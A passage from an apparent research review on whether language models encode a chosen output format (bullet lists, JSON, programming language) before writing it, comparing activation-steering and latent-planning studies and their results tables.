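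A vector may not have the effect its name suggests. In a related experiment, vectors built from instructions to avoid a given word often promoted that word. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. A vector built from "never use bullet points" might likewise produce bullets.

Vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 also steered the base versions, and for the smaller model they worked better than the base model's own vectors. This fits the view that tuning sharpens what a base model already represents, at least for requested formats.

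### What a prompt does that a vector doesn't

In steering, researchers usually treat every token alike. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested whether prompts do the same. They took a response $y'$ that a model had written under an instruction, then ran the model over that same text twice, once after the prompt with the instruction ($x'$) and once after the prompt without it ($x$). At each response token $i$, the effect of the instruction is

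$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y') - h_i(x, y')$$

The response is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the prompt. When the instruction was to flatter the user, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was largest at punctuation between sentences and at points where the response could have become more or less flattering.

If format instructions work similarly, their effect should be strongest at line breaks and at the starts of sentences, where a list could begin. The effect might shrink after the first "1.", because both runs would contain a list by then. Heyman and Vandeputte don't plot this for format, but it would be easy to check with their method.

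They then trained a steering method whose strength varies by token. It adds $\alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z$ to each activation, where $z$ is a learned vector and

$$\lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w^\top h_i + b)$$

This is a small probe that sets the strength of the intervention. The training examples were successful responses to prompts with the instruction. The table shows how often each model followed IFEval's instructions, in percent:

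| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method, rerun | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Learned vector, same strength everywhere, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Learned vector, varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Learned vectors, varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
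| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction plus varying strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Varying the steering strength made a large difference. Steering alone came close to the written instruction in the first three models, and combining the two worked best. In a second comparison, which left out instructions that need a number or other detail, steering beat prompting in more cases. That comparison also excludes bullet lists and numbered sections, so it provides little evidence about the formats in this report other than JSON. Of the 26 kinds of instruction in the full set, 14 only name a language for the answer.

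The learned vectors in the table were trained to make the desired responses as probable as possible. This training can find a vector that produces a list even if the model never uses that vector by itself. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors to reproduce the activations that the instruction causes, which is a closer test of what the model does. On IFEval, these vectors usually gave lower accuracy, and for several kinds of instruction the training made almost no progress. They conclude that a single direction can't capture how a prompt works in those cases. A linear probe for format also reads a single direction, so it may detect only part of what controls the response.

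They also found that later layers can partly undo an unnatural intervention. Steering toward flattery with one fixed vector moved the activations at that layer further from those produced by a real instruction to flatter. Several layers later, the steered activations were closer to them than the unsteered ones were. An intervention can therefore succeed even if it creates a state that the model wouldn't normally reach.

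### Which layer steers a bullet list?

Heyman and Vandeputte report that they used the layers that worked best for Stolfo and colleagues' method. For bullet lists, however, the layers in the two papers are quite different. Counting the first layer as 1, and assuming that the earlier paper counts from 0, they are:

| Model | Total layers | Stolfo and colleagues | Heyman and Vandeputte |
|---|---|---|---|
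| Phi-3 Mini | 32 | 21 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 17 | 9 |

The assumption about counting seems safe because it makes the layers for lower-case letters match in three of the four models. With only eight validation prompts per instruction, one or two responses could easily change which layer comes out best, so the bullet-list layers are poor evidence about where a model represents lists.

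The JSON layers are even less informative. Heyman and Vandeputte steered at layers 16, 13, 16 and 21, exactly half of each model's depth. The same four layers recur for titles, numbered sections and several languages. They look like a default used when the search found nothing better, which would fit the earlier failure to find a useful JSON layer in three of the models.

### Steering a choice that the prompt leaves open

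Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) studied something closer to a free choice in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. When a user asks for code without naming a language, the model usually writes Python. The researchers tested whether a vector could change this default, and did the same for four pairs of software libraries, such as Matplotlib and Seaborn, which both draw charts.

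For each pair, they collected prompts that asked for one option and prompts that asked for the other. They averaged the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then added this difference to the activations at every token of neutral prompts. They used half of the data to choose the layer where this produced the target option most often, and tested that layer on the other half. The models were CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

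The vectors substantially shifted the choice of format in all three models. They often determined it almost completely in CodeGemma, but their effect in Llama was weaker and less consistent. Common options were easier to produce than rare ones. The vectors often still worked when the prompt asked for the opposite option. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had similar success steering models when system prompts and users conflicted.

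This experiment is the closest analogue to a model choosing its own format because it used neutral prompts. But the vectors came from prompts that named an option, so the study shows only that a direction for a *requested* language can override a default. The model may use a different direction, or none, when it chooses Python by itself. Removing the Python direction on neutral prompts, without adding anything else, would test this better.

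The evidence for the other requirements is also incomplete. Qwen3-32B classified which option each response used, but nobody ran the code to check that it still worked. Stronger steering made the output repetitive or cut it short. The paper doesn't include a test with random directions. The layer was chosen only by how often the target appeared, which could favour layers where steering does more damage.

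### "Here are three reasons:"

A vector can produce a list just by promoting markers, so it helps to look at the words before the first marker. A model that has prepared to write a list should also introduce it. The definition of planning that Nainani and colleagues applied to Gemma, outlined in the previous section, turns this idea into two strict tests. *Future-token encoding* requires that the feature's direction, multiplied by the model's output matrix, ranks the later token among its top few. *Precursor influence* requires that suppressing the feature changes the very next token, changes the text in between, and removes the later token.

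If a feature promotes the later token but matters only immediately before that token appears, the team calls it *improvisation*. They don't classify cases where the token already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

Take a response that begins "Here are three reasons:" and then starts a list with "1." Suppose that a feature at the end of the prompt promotes "1". Suppressing it there could have several results:

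| Response after suppression | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| An ordinary prose answer with a different opening | Planning, since both the opening and the marker depend on the feature |
| "Here are three reasons:" followed by prose | The feature affects the marker but not the words that introduce it |
| "Here are three reasons:" followed by "1." | The feature isn't needed for this list |
| Repeated or meaningless words | No conclusion |

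The second result would be the most interesting for a format probe. The signal at the end of the prompt would affect the format, but the model wouldn't meet the definition of planning, because the opening would be the same without the signal. Researchers could also paste the opening into the response before suppressing the feature. If "1." still follows, the opening is enough to produce the list without the earlier signal.

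Testing only the first word would miss some plans. The two kettle answers first differ at the fourteenth word, so researchers would have to apply the definition there too.

A harder problem is that the definition concerns one particular token, while a format can begin with any of several. A feature for lists in general might promote words like "steps" and "following" without ranking "1", "-" or "*" highly. It would then fail the first test even if suppressing it removed every list. Nainani and colleagues expect some formatting features to be among those that encode no future token. For format, it would make more sense to measure the total probability of all list markers, or the share of sampled responses that contain a list.

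Their own results show why the strict test is useful. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme in a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed both tests. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the end of the line. Gemma produced a suitable rhyme without a plan that the method could detect, and a model could produce a well-introduced list in the same way.

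### How planning changes with model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* makes a similar distinction between *forward planning*, in which an internal representation causes a later word, and *backward planning*, in which it also causes the words that lead up to that word. For a list, forward planning would produce the bullet or number that starts the first item, and backward planning would also produce an introduction such as "Here are three reasons:".

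In its test of "a" and "an", Qwen3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". The results depend strongly on size:

| Parameters | Behaviour when "an" is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always writes "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes writes "an", more often in the larger model |
| 14 billion | Writes "an" over 80% of the time |

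In a similar test with numbers, the smaller models could often work out the answer but still failed to make the earlier verb agree with it, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". A model with the same weakness might write a list after an introduction that doesn't lead into one.

The study also intervened on features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. The increase occurred even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have part of the mechanism. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", which the models favour anyway. If formats behave similarly, interventions may have little effect where the model strongly favours lists, and more where it would have to depart from its usual format.

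Multiplying random features didn't improve performance, though setting random ones to zero occasionally harmed it. The steering studies lack this control. The result suggests that a drop in performance after removing a feature is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature than a gain after strengthening it.

Longer plans were rare. The larger models completed rhyming couplets more than half of the time. They often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the whole line to fit it. When the researchers steered models towards chosen words in prose, both kinds of planning improved with size, and forward planning developed faster. Much of the work on early format signals uses models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. In such models, a list signal may be more likely to affect the list marker than the wording of the sentence before it. But a phrase like "Here are three reasons:" is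 short and common, so it probably requires less planning than fitting a line of verse to a rhyme.

### Requests change more than the markers

Behaviour can also show whether a format request affects a response before any marker appears. For example, the prompt can ask for JSON, or the software can enforce it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would make the JSON invalid. A request can affect everything the model computes after reading it, while constrained decoding acts only when the software picks each token.

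Comparing four conditions separates these effects:

| | Ordinary decoding | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No request in the prompt | Baseline | Effect of the decoder |
| Request in the prompt | Effect of the request | Both |

If the answers get worse in the bottom left cell, the request alone is responsible. Heyman and Vandeputte's results cover the left-hand column. Adding an instruction to the prompt lowered a judge's coherence rating from 92.4 to 84.6 out of 100 for Phi-3, from 94.3 to 88.6 for Gemma 2 2B, from 90.5 to 81.5 for Mistral and from 96.6 to 94.8 for Gemma 2 9B. The software blocked no tokens, so the instructions changed something besides the required form.

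This is only weak evidence about format, because many of the instructions asked for answers in languages such as Punjabi or Swahili, which small models may write poorly. The recovery of length when models answered freely and then rewrote their answers, described in the previous section, suggests the same thing but has its own confounds. Neither result shows which activation carries the request's effect. The request might affect answers equally whether a model stores "use bullets" at the end of the prompt or attends back to those words throughout the response.

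### Which results concern a free choice?

The studies differ in where their directions or features came from and in what the test prompts left open:

| Study | Source of the direction or feature | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Prompts with and without a format request | Whether the response had the requested form |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Responses to format requests | The same |
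| Rahman and colleagues | Prompts that named a language or library | Programming language or library |
| Nainani and colleagues | Autoencoder features | A later token in code or verse |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Features for a planned word | A later word and the words before it |

Stolfo and colleagues, and Heyman and Vandeputte, tested steering on prompts that leave the format open, and it replaced the model's own choice with a requested format. Neither study looked for the signal behind the original choice. Rahman and colleagues changed a real default, but it was a choice of programming language, and they used a direction learned from requests. The two planning studies come closest to showing that a model uses its own internal signal, since they intervened on features that were already active as the model wrote, but those features concerned individual words.

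There is reasonable evidence that a direction learned from format requests can change a response's format, and that some models use information about a word before they write it. None of these experiments found a signal at the end of the prompt for a format the model chose freely and then changed the format by altering only that signal.
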